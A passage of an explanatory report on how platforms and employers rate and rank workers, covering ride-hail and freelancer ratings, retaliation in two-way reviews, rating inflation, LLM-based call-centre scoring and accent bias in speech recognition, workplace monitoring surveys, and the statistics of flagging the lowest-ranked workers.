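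Dropping extreme ratings can reduce the noise. Fortune (2018) reported that Lyft had announced it would drop the lowest rating for each 100 rides. A driver with three one-star and 97 five-star ratings would rise from 4.88 to 4.92. Because the rule raises nearly everyone's score, it helps workers most when the threshold is a fixed number.

### Low ratings for things workers can't control

Platforms also discard some ratings because of what caused them. By September 2023, Uber had stopped counting ratings with complaints about price, traffic, bad maps or mechanical problems with the car, and one- and two-star ratings from abusive riders. It also removes ratings from riders who consistently give low ones, according to Uber (2023). Lyft's *Ratings and cancellations* (2019) sets out a similar rule for ratings of four stars or fewer.

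Whether this works depends on the reason the customer gives. If traffic makes a rider late for a flight but the rider selects a complaint about the driving, the driver's average will fall. Uber tells drivers that a low rating caused by traffic will not count, but tells riders only that it "may exclude" such a rating in some cases. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) reports complaints from gig workers in India about penalties for traffic and other things they could not control. The study draws on 16 interviews, too few to establish how common the problem is, and covers several kinds of platform.

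Unlike a rider in a traffic jam, a client in another country may not know why a freelancer has stopped replying. Hasan and Hasan studied this through interviews with 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025. They identified 149 incidents in which something disrupted a freelancer's work or a client or platform penalised the freelancer. In 65 of these, the trouble began with a power cut, an internet failure, a broken device, illness or another absence.

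Of the 65 breakdowns, 44 caused only disruption, which freelancers handled by renegotiating deadlines or sending files over mobile data. The other 21 led to lasting penalties, 17 of them through clients. One man's power and internet failed just after he delivered a project on the final day. He thought the client took his silence for lying, and the client left a bad review.

In July 2024 the Bangladeshi government shut down the internet nationwide for several days during protests. Meem Jahan, a web designer, lost five of seven clients. The two who stayed had seen the news on the BBC. Another freelancer kept some Bangladeshi clients because he could phone them, but could not reach those abroad. These comparisons support Hasan and Hasan's explanation that clients blame the worker when they can't see the cause. But the clients may have differed in other ways, such as how urgently they needed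 the work.

The study has less evidence for the next step, in which the platform stores the client's mistake as a score. In 15 of the 17 penalties that came through clients, the client left or hired someone else, and only two were bad ratings. Another four penalties came through the platform's own ranking or account systems. One woman spent about a month in hospital, unable to open her account on the freelance site Fiverr, and said she lost her profile as a result. The platforms' role may be larger than these counts reflect, because freelancers often didn't know why their ranking had fallen. They blamed unexplained platform rules for 27 of the 36 ranking falls and account restrictions they described.

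Recovery was slow. Freelancers fully recovered from only two of the 21 penalties and never recovered from eight. Some bought batteries or a second internet connection, and ten took low-paid jobs to keep their profiles active or earn ratings. Five of the nine freelancers with backup equipment had suffered penalties, compared with eight of the 21 without it, but several had bought the equipment only after losing a client. City freelancers fared worse than those in district towns, despite having better power and internet. Hasan and Hasan suggest this was because they had more foreign clients to lose.

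Fiverr already has a rule that could help. It does not lower a freelancer's Success Score when clients fail to respond, but it makes no similar allowance for the freelancer's own outages. Hasan and Hasan propose that platforms stop calculating response rates during confirmed regional outages and tell clients what has happened. No one has tested this on platform data. Hasan and Hasan conducted their interviews for a broader project, did not ask directly how outages affected ratings, and did not speak to any clients.

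### Two-way rating and retaliation

Two-way rating can make both sides less honest, depending on who rates first and when each rating becomes visible.

eBay's early system shows the difficulty. Buyers and sellers rated each other publicly, and each rating appeared as soon as someone posted it. Suppose a lamp arrived broken. If the buyer complained first, the seller could post a complaint about the buyer in return. If the buyer waited for the seller to go first, the seller could wait too. Many buyers would decide that an honest complaint wasn't worth the risk and either post something polite or stay silent, so the seller's record looked better than the service. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback about buyers. This protected buyers, but it also took away the sellers' means of warning each other.

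Ride platforms keep two-way rating but hide the individual ratings. Uber asks the rider and driver to rate each other after the trip, and neither finds out what the other gave. It also waits seven days before adding a driver's rating to the rider's average. Without the delay, a rider whose average fell from 5.0 after ten trips to 4.73 after the eleventh would know that the last driver gave two stars. Lyft won't match a rider and driver again if either gives the other three stars or fewer.

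Some platforms need to publish reviews because customers use them to choose a provider. They can avoid retaliation with simultaneous reveal, which hides both reviews until each side has submitted one or the review period ends. This way, a host can't read a guest's review and then write a bad one in response.

Airbnb tested simultaneous reveal in a large experiment in 2014, which Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) analysed in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems*. One group's reviews appeared immediately, while the other group's were revealed simultaneously. Hosts in the second group wrote roughly a tenth more reviews and guests wrote slightly more, partly because submitting a review was the quickest way to read the other person's. Retaliation and returning praise for praise both became less common. Average ratings fell slightly, and the researchers found no sign that the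 change steered guests away from worse hosts.

If fear of retaliation were the main reason for high ratings, removing it should have lowered them much more. Airbnb guests have often met the host or stayed in the host's home, so they may be reluctant to criticise even when the host can't retaliate.

Hidden ratings don't protect a worker during the job. A driver with an abusive passenger still has to consider the rating the passenger may give at the end. In *Resilience through resistance*, a review of research and surveys by the International Labour Organization (ILO), Williams and Rani (2026) conclude that ratings put workers under significant pressure to accept mistreatment. A driver can give the passenger one star in return, but a low rating harms a passenger much less than it harms a driver.

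### What a low score costs each side

Uber drivers risked losing access over low ratings for years before riders did. In May 2019, the company began removing riders in the United States and Canada whose ratings were significantly below their city's average, according to the World Economic Forum's *Uber will start deactivating riders with low ratings* (2019). Uber expected to remove only a small number of riders. Drivers at the time risked removal if their ratings fell below 4.6.

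Riders and drivers rate each other on the same five-star scale, but the ratings give riders power over drivers that drivers don't have over them, because drivers have more to lose. A driver who loses an account loses income, and perhaps can no longer pay for a car bought for the job, while a rider has to use another app, a taxi or a bus. Even a small drop can matter to a driver near 4.85, but a rider who slips from 4.9 to 4.8 is unlikely to notice.

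It isn't clear how many workers lose their accounts because of ratings. In the ILO surveys that Williams and Rani cite, 19% of taxi drivers and 15% of delivery workers on platforms had been deactivated, but those figures cover all causes. Uber's *Understanding why drivers and delivery people can lose access to their accounts* lists expired documents and failed identity checks as the most common reasons, so ratings probably account for a minority of cases at Uber. The threat of removal could still influence how drivers behave, even if the company rarely carries it out.

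Drivers who lose their accounts over ratings may find the decision hard to challenge. In Colorado they have 30 days to appeal, and Uber promises to answer within 14 days unless circumstances outside its control cause a delay. Drivers can send dashcam footage and other evidence, but because ratings are anonymous, they may not know which of 500 trips to send footage from.

### Why most scores are close to five

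A minimum rating of 4.5 out of 5 makes sense only because nearly all workers score higher. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) studied how ratings become this high in *Reputation Inflation*, using years of records from a large online labour market. Clients gave workers five stars on about a third of jobs at first, and on about 85% less than a decade later.

They attribute the rise to clients' reluctance to harm workers. A four-star rating does no damage when the average is 4.0, but it can lose a worker the next job when the average is 4.8, so a client who was fairly satisfied gives five stars to be kind. That raises the average and makes four stars even more harmful. This can happen without any fear of retaliation, which may be why simultaneous reveal changed Airbnb's ratings so little.

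Public ratings might also have risen because workers got better or the worst ones left. To test this, the researchers used private feedback, which the platform collected from clients without showing it to workers or future clients. If clients had become happier, private feedback should have risen along with the public ratings, but it did not. The platform later began showing future clients a summary of each worker's private feedback, and those scores then started to rise. This is strong evidence that clients become more generous when their ratings have consequences, though it comes from a single marketplace.

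When rating inflation leads almost every satisfied customer to give five stars, the average no longer separates good work from excellent work. Differences between workers then depend mostly on how often each one meets an unhappy customer. Suppose two drivers have 500 ratings each, all ones and fives. One has ten one-star ratings and the other has twenty, so their averages are 4.92 and 4.84. Only the first would qualify for Uber's higher tiers in New York, although both received five stars on at least 96% of their rated trips.

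Asking customers to explain ratings below five stars may inflate ratings further, since five becomes the quickest answer. But the platform needs those explanations to discard ratings about traffic, so removing the question would hurt drivers.

### Rating managers and colleagues

Employers use a version of two-way rating too. Managers rate their staff, and in upward feedback the staff also rate their manager. The fear of retaliation is stronger than between a taxi driver and a passenger, because a manager can affect someone's pay for years.

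Firms usually deal with this by making ratings anonymous. *The Effects of Feedback Accountability on Upward Appraisal Ratings* (Antonioni, 1994) found that employees whose managers would know who gave each rating rated them higher than employees who rated anonymously. Averaging the ratings protects employees less in small teams. If a manager with three staff sees an average of 3 out of 5 and is sure that two of them gave a 4, the third must have given a 1.

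Google staff rated their managers anonymously, and the company kept the results separate from decisions on managers' pay, according to *Work Rules!* (2015) by Laszlo Bock, its former head of human resources. Keeping pay separate gives managers less reason to retaliate over poor ratings, but also less reason to change.

Anonymity can also protect people who attack a rival. In 2015 Kantor and Streitfeld of the New York Times described a tool that let Amazon's office staff send comments about colleagues to their managers. The managers knew who wrote each comment, but the colleague usually did not. Some employees said people used it to sabotage each other because they competed in the same rankings. Amazon replied that most comments were positive and that the tool was no different from sending an email. Both accounts could be true, because even a few hostile comments may matter when a manager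 must rank someone at the bottom.

Bridgewater Associates, an American hedge fund, instead made ratings open. Staff used an app called the Dot Collector to score each other from 1 to 10 on dozens of qualities during meetings, and everyone could see who had given which score. In a 2017 talk, the fund's founder, Ray Dalio, showed that a recent graduate had given him a 3 for how well he balanced open-mindedness and assertiveness.

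Bridgewater also weighted people's votes by their "believability", a measure of their record in the subject. If three colleagues rate a proposal 8, 4 and 4, the simple average is 5.3. If the first colleague's rating counts three times as much as each of the others', the average becomes (24 + 4 + 4)/5 = 6.4. Such weights can make a score more accurate if they reflect real expertise, but the result then depends heavily on who sets them. In *The Fund* (2023), the journalist Rob Copeland reported that Bridgewater made Dalio the baseline for believability, which protected his standing from low ratings. Dalio has dismissed the book as inaccurate.

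Dalio's book, *Principles* (2017), recommends tying performance measures "at least loosely" to pay. Other firms have disclosed less. The Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan introduced a mobile tool in 2017 that let employees request and send feedback at any time, but how much that feedback counts towards bonuses isn't public.

Peer ratings also depend heavily on who does the rating. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings*, analysed ratings of more than 4,000 managers by their bosses, colleagues and subordinates. Over half of the variance came from the habits and views of individual raters, and much less from the managers' performance. Such differences tend to average out across a driver's 500 riders, but not across an employee's four colleagues, one of whom may be a harsh rater who stays on the team for years.

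## Surveys and interviews: automated scoring in call centres, offices and restaurants

Company records and help pages describe a few large firms in detail. Surveys cover thousands of employers, but they depend on what people know and are willing to report.

### How common the tools are

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) is based on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The managers reported whether their firms used software for any of 15 tasks. Four of these involve instructing workers (such as allocating shifts), seven monitoring them (such as tracking work speed) and four evaluating them (such as setting targets or keeping a leaderboard). The table gives the percentage who said yes. Its last column comes from *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response by TUAC, the body that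 represents trade unions at the OECD.

| | Any tool | Instruct | Monitor | Evaluate | Monitor conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 55 |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 79 | 69 | 67 | 35 | 6 |
| Japan | 40 | 25 | 32 | 11 | 8 |

More than three-quarters of the US managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools. Across all six countries, more firms used software to reward good performance (23%) than to punish poor performance (14%).

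The totals are high partly because the definition is broad. The OECD counts any software that fully or partly automates a manager's task, even if it only collects data, so an electronic time clock may be enough. A firm counts if it uses just one of the 15 tools. If only 10% of firms used each tool, and firms adopted them independently, 1 − 0.9^15 = 79% of firms would have at least one. That happens to match the European figure, although the real tools aren't equally common and firms that adopt one often adopt several. A firm also counts in full even if the software covers only ten of its thousand employees.

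Surveys of workers give much lower figures. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) found that software automatically set the schedules of 24% of EU workers and allocated tasks to 21%. Automatic evaluation was rarer, and was most common among clerical workers and in finance, retail, hospitality and IT. More than 70,000 people answered this survey, according to the European Commission (2025). In Eurofound's *A new world of work*, 17% of European workers say that a computer programme monitors their performance to a large or some extent. These figures could be too low, since workers may not know about a score that only managers see. They are still a better guide than the OECD's figures to how many people software monitors or scores, because the OECD counted firms rather than workers.

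In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who used the tools said their decisions had improved, because they had more information, decided faster and had more freedom to decide. But nearly two-thirds reported at least one problem. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. Another 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic, so a worker who appeals a score to one of these managers may not get an explanation. About 63% of firms said they consulted workers about the tools, though TUAC points out that they mainly consulted managers.

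### How software scores a call

Call centres recorded and timed their staff long before they had language models. Supervisors typically listened to under 5% of calls and marked each one on a scorecard, but software can mark every call. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes how the newer systems work. The three researchers were at Observe.AI, which sells this kind of software.

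The system records the call, and speech recognition turns the recording into text. A language model reads the text and answers the questions on the scorecard, such as "Did the agent greet the customer?" If there are ten questions and the model answers yes to nine, the call scores 90. The model may also write coaching notes for the agent. Other products use sentiment analysis, which estimates from words or tone of voice whether a conversation was positive or negative. The employer averages each agent's scores for the month and may pay a bonus to agents above a threshold.

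Marking every call makes an agent's average depend less on chance. Suppose an agent takes 500 calls a month, with a true average score of 88 and a standard deviation of 15 points between calls, and the bonus requires an average of 85. If a supervisor marks five calls chosen at random, the average has a standard error of 15/√5 = 6.7 points, and the agent will miss the bonus about a third of the time. If software marks all 500, the standard error is 0.7 points and the agent will almost never miss it. But marking more calls doesn't remove a systematic error. If the software takes five points off every call because of the agent's accent, the agent will average about 83 and miss the bonus almost every month.

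### Errors in the transcript and the grading

Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some accents than with others. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, recorded 156 people with 14 English accents acting out calls between agents and customers, then tested 12 speech-recognition models on the recordings. These are some of the error rates, in per cent:

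| Accent | Average of 12 models | Most accurate model overall |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| General US | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| African American Vernacular | 10.1 | 7.2 |
| British | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| Indian | 13.9 | 10.3 |
| Scottish | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| Singaporean | 14.8 | 10.9 |

The effect on a worker's score depends on how the software grades the text. Suppose a scorecard requires an eight-word legal statement, and the software gives the mark only if all eight words appear in the transcript. If errors were independent, the best model would transcribe the whole statement correctly 66% of the time for a General US speaker and 39% for a Scottish speaker, even if both said it perfectly. A language model can often work out a garbled phrase from its context, so grading with one should produce a smaller gap than strict matching.

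The choice of software can matter as much as the accent. The error rate for Indian English was 33.0% with one version of OpenAI's Whisper and 11.9% with the next. Beck and colleagues recorded only 10 to 16 people for each accent, so a few unclear speakers could shift an accent's error rates by a point or two. Such a shift is unlikely to explain why the Scottish rate is about double the General US rate for nearly every model.

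*Connecting the Dots* (2026), which compares speech-recognition models in order of release, describes the gaps between mainstream and minority varieties of English as enduring. Whether the gaps are shrinking depends on how they are measured. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), the older wav2vec2-large had error rates of 26.3% for white speakers and 41.6% for Black speakers, while the newer Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had rates of 2.8% and 8.5%. The difference fell from 15.3 percentage points to 5.7, but the rate for Black speakers rose from 1.6 to 3 times the white rate. The difference in points probably matters more for a worker's score, because each wrong word could lose the worker a mark.

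Automated grades can be inconsistent even when the transcript is accurate. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues took 3,000 real transcripts and changed details that should not affect the grade, such as the agent's name, while keeping the meaning of the conversation. They had 18 language models grade the different versions. The share of yes-or-no answers that changed ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. Larger models tended to be more consistent, but more accurate models weren't always fairer.

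These figures measure inconsistency, which is not the same as discrimination. If ten answers in a hundred change when "John" becomes "Sathya", and five change in each direction, the two agents have the same average. A group loses out only if more answers change against it than in its favour. Models can also give different answers to the same question asked twice, so the name may not have caused every change.

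Telling the model about the agent's past performance had the largest effect, changing up to 16.4% of answers. One unlucky month could therefore lead to harsher grades in the next. Instructing the models to be fair helped only modestly. A simpler remedy is to leave past scores out of what the model reads, but cues in the way people talk are harder to remove because they are part of the call.

Averaging can also introduce error. An agent who handles complaints will have angrier customers than one who takes new orders, and that anger may lower the agent's sentiment score even if the agent did nothing wrong. Employers can reduce this error by comparing agents only with others who take the same kind of call.

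### What call-centre workers report

Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, studied British call centres in telecoms and finance. More than 700 workers answered their survey in November 2025. It found that 81.3% of agents were under constant voice recording. The researchers say this typically includes sentiment analysis, but the share of agents with a sentiment score may be lower than 81.3%.

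They also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres, who said that sentiment scores could affect variable pay by up to 40%. For an agent who earns 10% of their income through bonuses, that would be up to 4% of total income. Some workers had seen their scores drop without explanation after the software arrived. Managers and suppliers said that it analysed only the technical content of a conversation, but many representatives suspected that it also reacted to tone or accent, or put neurodivergent staff at a disadvantage.

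The tests of speech recognition make the worry about accents plausible, but a lower score doesn't prove that the software is wrong. Software that marks every call might find an agent's bad calls that a supervisor missed by sampling only a few. To check, an employer could have people mark a random sample of calls without seeing the software's scores, then compare the two sets of scores for agents with different accents.

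Some of the call centres let employees ask a manager to review a call with a bad score, while others made this difficult. Workers seemed to feel less negative about the software where they could challenge scores easily and managers could correct them. Many managers had only a limited understanding of how the software worked. They could listen to a call again and overrule its score, but they might not be able to tell the agent how to avoid the same problem. EU law will require human oversight of such systems from December 2027, but Britain has no equivalent rule.

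Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026), in *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, give reasons to be careful about relying on managers. In 2022 and early 2023 they interviewed 34 call-centre workers at BT and Teleperformance, 22 in Britain and 12 in Greece. Many thought their supervisor mattered more than the software. A lenient supervisor could ignore a break that ran two minutes over, while a strict one could use the same record against the worker. One BT worker said that bored managers would pick a new statistic to monitor. Another had heard from a senior person in human resources that managers who wanted to get rid of somebody would find a reason in the system. That account is second-hand, but it describes a real weakness of human review, since managers who have the discretion to correct unfair scores can also apply fair ones selectively.

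The interviews also show that a score can leave out the reason for a result. BT measured "adherence", or how closely workers kept to their schedule. If the target were 96%, an agent on an eight-hour shift could be off schedule for about 19 minutes. Four calls that each ran five minutes into a break would use up 20, although the agent could not have hung up on the customers. An older adviser at BT listened to customers first and did the paperwork afterwards, so his cases took longer. A colleague said the company eventually managed him out.

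At Teleperformance in Greece, workers got daily feedback comparing them with their team, and managers compiled league tables. Bonuses depended on these statistics and on two evaluations a week. One worker said the constant comparison meant "everyone performs for themselves". Some people put heavy objects on their keyboards so the system would register activity while they were away.

Both studies relied partly on unions to find participants. Dencik and colleagues recruited through union contacts, direct approaches and personal networks, and many of the BT workers were union members. Union members may be unhappier than their colleagues, or they may just know the rules better and feel safer talking about them. Such a sample is good evidence of how a bonus scheme works or what a manager said, but a poor basis for estimating how many workers are unhappy. Union representatives often negotiate pay,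 so they should know whether a sentiment score can affect it, though they are less reliable on how the average agent feels.

In autumn 2025, a South Korean union federation surveyed 168 call-centre workers, and 60.8% said AI had made their conditions worse (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). If the sample was random, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way, so a majority of all workers would probably agree. But the margin of error doesn't account for bias if angry workers were more likely to respond, and a larger survey that recruited people the same way would have the same problem.

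The British finding about review is more reliable. Pannini and Benassi compared workplaces, and their interviewees were all union representatives, so a general tendency to complain can't easily explain why feelings were better in some workplaces than in others. The more serious problem is that they studied only eight call centres, and those with easy reviews may also have had friendlier managers or better pay.

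### Offices and restaurants

Office software often scores workers by their computer activity. In 2022 Jodi Kantor and Arya Sundaram of the New York Times reported that eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States tracked the productivity of individual workers. One finance executive's employer paid her only for minutes its software counted as active, so she had to request credit for work on paper. A hospice in Minnesota gave its chaplains one point for visiting a dying patient and a quarter of a point for phoning grieving relatives. Chaplains said this encouraged quick visits to people who were easy to reach.

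In restaurants, customers supply some of the scores. In 2018, Caroline O'Donovan of BuzzFeed News reported on the payment tablets that some American chains put on tables, which also asked diners to rate their visit. Some managers used the ratings to decide who got better shifts, and servers complained that customers marked them down for the food or the prices. Ride platforms discard some ratings given for problems outside the driver's control, but a restaurant manager who sees only an average can't do the same.

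Newer systems monitor the conversation itself. In February 2026 Burger King said it was testing an AI assistant in workers' headsets at about 500 US restaurants. The software can detect phrases such as "please" and "thank you" to help managers judge how friendly the service is. Burger King said the aim was coaching, not scoring individuals. A restaurant-wide average is much less threatening to staff than a ranking of named workers, but the company could later produce such a ranking from the same recordings if the system can tell the headsets apart.

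Some technology companies have started ranking office staff by how much they use AI. In 2026 Amazon had internal leaderboards showing how many tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) each employee used. The Financial Times reported in May that some employees were giving an AI tool unnecessary tasks to raise their totals. Amazon had told staff that the totals would not count in performance reviews, but some believed managers were watching the figures anyway. Token counts may show who has not tried the tools, but they measure very little else. An engineer who solves a problem with one good request uses fewer tokens than one who needs twenty, and people who know they are on a leaderboard have a reason to use more tokens than they need.

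A score has the most serious consequences when an employer uses it to decide whom to lay off. In August 2021 Xsolla, a video game payments company, dismissed about 150 people in Russia. Its chief executive told them that the company had analysed their activity in email, chats and work software and classed them as "unengaged and unproductive". Those records would have shown little of the work of somebody who solved problems by phone or in person.

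In Britain, three make-up artists at Estée Lauder lost their jobs in a redundancy round based on sales and employment records and automated scores from a video interview. The BBC and the Times reported in 2022 that the three challenged the decision and the company settled with them. Workers can improve a weekly score after a bad week, but they have no such chance once they are laid off, so reliability matters more in layoffs than in almost any other use of scores. Reporters look for striking cases, and it is not clear how many employers choose people for layoffs this way.

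### Working for the score

Studies of warehouse workers and couriers describe how people change their behaviour when they know that software is recording it. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) spent two years observing the online communities of Amazon warehouse workers and interviewing 16 of the workers. They found that the tracking system's records did not always match the work people had done, and that somebody then had to correct them by hand. Amazon's own documents provide for such corrections through exemptions.

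The workers also had what they called "tricks" for dealing with the system. Cheon and Erickson compare these with the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy described in a factory, where machine operators competed to beat their quotas. The game made a dull job bearable and increased the factory's output. Some tricks may likewise be a kind of resistance that still helps the employer meet its targets. They make productivity figures harder to interpret, because a high rate could mean that a worker is fast, has found a trick, or both. Sixteen interviews are too few to estimate how much the tricks distort the rates.

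Couriers also have to think about what customers can see. For *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), Meng, Shi and colleagues interviewed 23 customers and 17 couriers who used Chinese food-delivery apps. Customers could follow the courier on a map but usually couldn't see that a restaurant was late or that the courier had several orders. When a courier stopped moving on the map, customers tended to take it as a sign of laziness. Couriers knew this, and some chose routes that looked sensible on the map over faster ones.

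This evidence from customers themselves supports Hasan and Hasan's explanation of why clients penalised Bangladeshi freelancers for power cuts. Meng and colleagues' findings also suggest that more data can make a rating less fair. A customer who sees on a map that the courier has stood still for ten minutes may feel sure of the reason, whereas without the map they would know only that dinner was late. The researchers suggest that platforms should show the causes of delays as well as the courier's position. However, the customers and couriers were not discussing the same deliveries, so the study can't show how often customers were wrong.

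Workers might accept close monitoring more readily if they understood the rules. *When Algorithms Manage Humans* (Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues, 2025) examined this in a survey of 464 Indian gig workers in food delivery, ride-hailing and logistics. The survey found a U-shaped pattern in how strongly supportive treatment by a platform, such as training and fair pay, goes together with good performance. This doesn't mean that workers perform best under very light or very strict control.

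The researchers assume that support works by giving workers a sense of mutual commitment, which makes them perform better. They found that this effect on performance was lowest under moderate algorithmic control and higher when control was light or strict. As a made-up example, one extra point of support might go with 0.3 extra points of performance under light or strict control, but only 0.1 under moderate control. The equivalent effect on wellbeing stayed positive and changed little across levels of control.

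To estimate the curve, they used double machine learning, which predicts the variables of interest from background facts such as age, experience and platform, removes the predicted part, and estimates the relationship in what is left. This method allows for curved relationships that an ordinary regression could miss, but it can't correct for differences between workers that the survey didn't record.

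Arunkumar and colleagues attribute the U-shaped curve to clarity. They argue that under moderate control, the software restricts workers without making clear what they should do, whereas strict control can work well if the rules are transparent and workers can get mistakes corrected. But their questions about control mainly measured how strict it was and hardly measured how clear it was, so the survey supports the curve better than the explanation. Workers also rated their own performance, and those who feel well treated may rate both the platform and themselves highly. Comparing records of completed jobs from before and after a platform explained its rules would better test whether clarity improves performance.

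## Theory and statistics: what a ranking can show about a worker

Even if an employer's records were flawless, with no missing scans and no errors in transcripts, a ranking could still pick out the wrong people, because a good worker can score poorly in some weeks.

### How many of the lowest 5% belong there

Suppose a rule flags the lowest-scoring 5% of 1,000 workers, or 50 people. Each score is the sum of the worker's true productivity (their usual rate) and chance, which are independent and normally distributed (they follow a bell curve). Reliability is 0.5, so true productivity accounts for half the variance in scores. If true productivity and chance each have a standard deviation of 1, scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.414. The lowest 5% of a normal distribution is more than 1.645 standard deviations below average. The 50 slowest workers therefore have true productivity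 more than 1.645 below average, while the rule flags scores more than 1.645 × 1.414 = 2.326 below average.

A worker with true productivity t falls below that line with probability Φ(−2.326 − t), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. This probability is 1% for an average worker (t = 0), 25% for someone exactly at the true 5% mark and 57% for someone at t = −2.5. It averages 0.398 over the 50 slowest workers, and 50 × 0.398 = 19.9. The rule therefore flags about 20 of the 50 slowest workers and about 30 people who are not among them.

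Averaging four such periods cuts the variance due to chance from 1 to 0.25 and raises reliability to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The line moves to −1.645 × √1.25 = −1.839, and the probability of falling below it becomes Φ((−1.839 − t)/0.5). This probability now averages 0.628 over the 50 slowest workers, so about 31 of them fall below the line.

| True productivity | Workers | Flagged on one period | Flagged on the average of four |
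|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest 5% | 50 | 20 | 31 |
| Next 5% | 50 | 10 | 11 |
| Next 10% | 100 | 10 | 6 |
| Fastest 80% | 800 | 10 | 1 |

(The last column adds up to 49 because of rounding.)

*Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2020) gives a general formula for such errors. When an employer selects the top 10% and reliability is 0.5, 52.6% of the people selected are not truly in the top 10%. The normal curve is symmetrical, so the same error rate applies to the bottom 10%. Many of these errors are near misses, and half of the people wrongly selected are within about 0.53 standard deviations of the true cut-off. A ranking this accurate may be good enough for deciding whom to coach, but it is a weak basis for dismissal.

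An employer could limit the share of flagged workers who are flagged by mistake, instead of always flagging 5%. Gu and Koenker show how to do this, and their method selects fewer people when the data are noisy. If the employer wanted at least 80% of the people it flagged to truly be in the slowest 5%, it could flag only about two of the 1,000 workers using one period's scores, or about 25 using the average of four periods' scores.

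Requiring several flags before dismissal also protects people from bad luck, but the protection weakens the longer flags count. Suppose the employer ranks workers every week, with a reliability of 0.5, and dismisses anyone with three flags in 12 weeks. An average worker has a 0.02% chance of dismissal, compared with 88% for someone two standard deviations below average. A worker one standard deviation below average, who is faster than 16% of colleagues, has a 9% chance. If flags count for a year instead, that worker's chance of collecting three rises to 87%.

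### What these numbers depend on

An employer can estimate reliability by checking how closely workers' scores in one week correlate with their scores in another. This works if true productivity stays the same and luck is independent from week to week, but either assumption may fail.

*The impact of job complexity and performance measurement on the temporal consistency* (2005), a review of job performance studies, starts from evidence that individual performance changes over time. Averaging four months of scores reduces the role of chance, but it can also penalise someone who has already improved. *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings* similarly warns that hospitals' ranks may change because their quality has changed.

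Luck can also persist from week to week. If half the variance due to luck comes from awkward aisles that workers keep for months, the correlation between weeks would be 0.75, even though true productivity accounts for only half the total variance. Averaging four weeks would raise true productivity's share to 0.62, compared with 0.8 if luck varied independently each week. *Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures* notes the same problem in medicine, where failing to adjust properly for differences between patients can inflate estimates of reliability. A warehouse could test for persistent luck by moving people between aisles at random and seeing whether low scores follow the worker or stay with the aisle.

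Chance is also more likely to put people with few recorded hours at the bottom of a ranking. Henderson and Newton (2013) point out in *Making the cut* that ranking by raw scores tends to put the noisiest measurements at the extremes. For example, two workers might both have exactly average productivity, with one measured over 40 hours and the other over five. If chance gives the 40-hour score a standard deviation of 4 items an hour, it gives the five-hour score a standard deviation of 4 × √8 = 11.3. The full-time worker then has a 0.6% chance of falling below a line set 10 items an hour under the average, and the five-hour worker has a 19% chance. Statisticians can correct for this by moving each score towards the average, and moving less reliable scores further. Gu and Koenker show that this leaves the order unchanged when all the scores are equally precise, so it helps only when precision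 varies.

The normal distribution is an assumption too. Gu and Koenker find that selection is somewhat easier when true quality has heavier tails, as in a workplace where a few people are far slower than everyone else.

A noisy score may still be better than a supervisor's opinion. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and found a reliability of 0.65, based on how closely supervisors agreed about the same workers. The figure was 0.68 for non-managerial jobs and 0.57 for managers. An older review, *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, found 0.52. With a reliability of 0.65, the 5% rule would identify about 25 of the 50 slowest workers. Two weeks of scanner data with a weekly reliability of 0.5 would do slightly better, since the two-week average has a reliability of 0.67. But these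 figures don't measure validity. Supervisors may agree because they share a prejudice, and a scanner may consistently miss something that any supervisor would notice.

### A threshold that rises with output

Even a perfectly reliable ranking can't show whether anyone's work is good enough. If each of the 1,000 workers packs ten more boxes an hour, the rule still flags the same 50 people.

A target based on recent output, such as Amazon's 25th percentile, can also rise as workers try to stay safely above it. Suppose workers average 100 items an hour with a standard deviation of 10, which puts the target at 93.3. If the slowest quarter speed up just enough to reach it, the next target is still 93.3. But a worker who aims exactly at the target will miss it whenever luck is bad, so it is safer to aim higher. If everyone below 98.3 speeds up to 98.3, that becomes the next target. If they then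 seek the same five-item margin, the following target is 103.3. The target can keep rising this way until workers can't or won't go faster.

Turnover can raise the target even if nobody speeds up. At a reliability of 0.5, the workers in the lowest 5% of scores have true rates averaging about 14.6 items an hour below the mean. Replacing them with recruits who reach the old average would raise the workforce's average by 0.05 × 14.6, or about 0.7 items an hour. Later rounds would add less, because the recruits would be joining a faster workforce.

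Workers who know that the target falls if they all slow down have a reason to hold back together. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It makes the ranking less informative, because a middling score may belong to a fast worker who is holding back. To find out whether this happens, an employer could promise some sites a fixed target for a year and compare their output with that of sites whose targets keep changing. A rising target alone is poor evidence that people are working harder, since better equipment or lighter products would also raise it.

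### Why firms still use ranks

Economists began to model jobs as contests in the early 1980s, in what they call tournament theory. In the simplest version, two equally able workers compete, each producing an amount that depends on effort and luck. The one who produces more gets the larger prize. Each worker increases effort until

cost of one more unit of output = (larger prize − smaller prize) × increase in the chance of winning.

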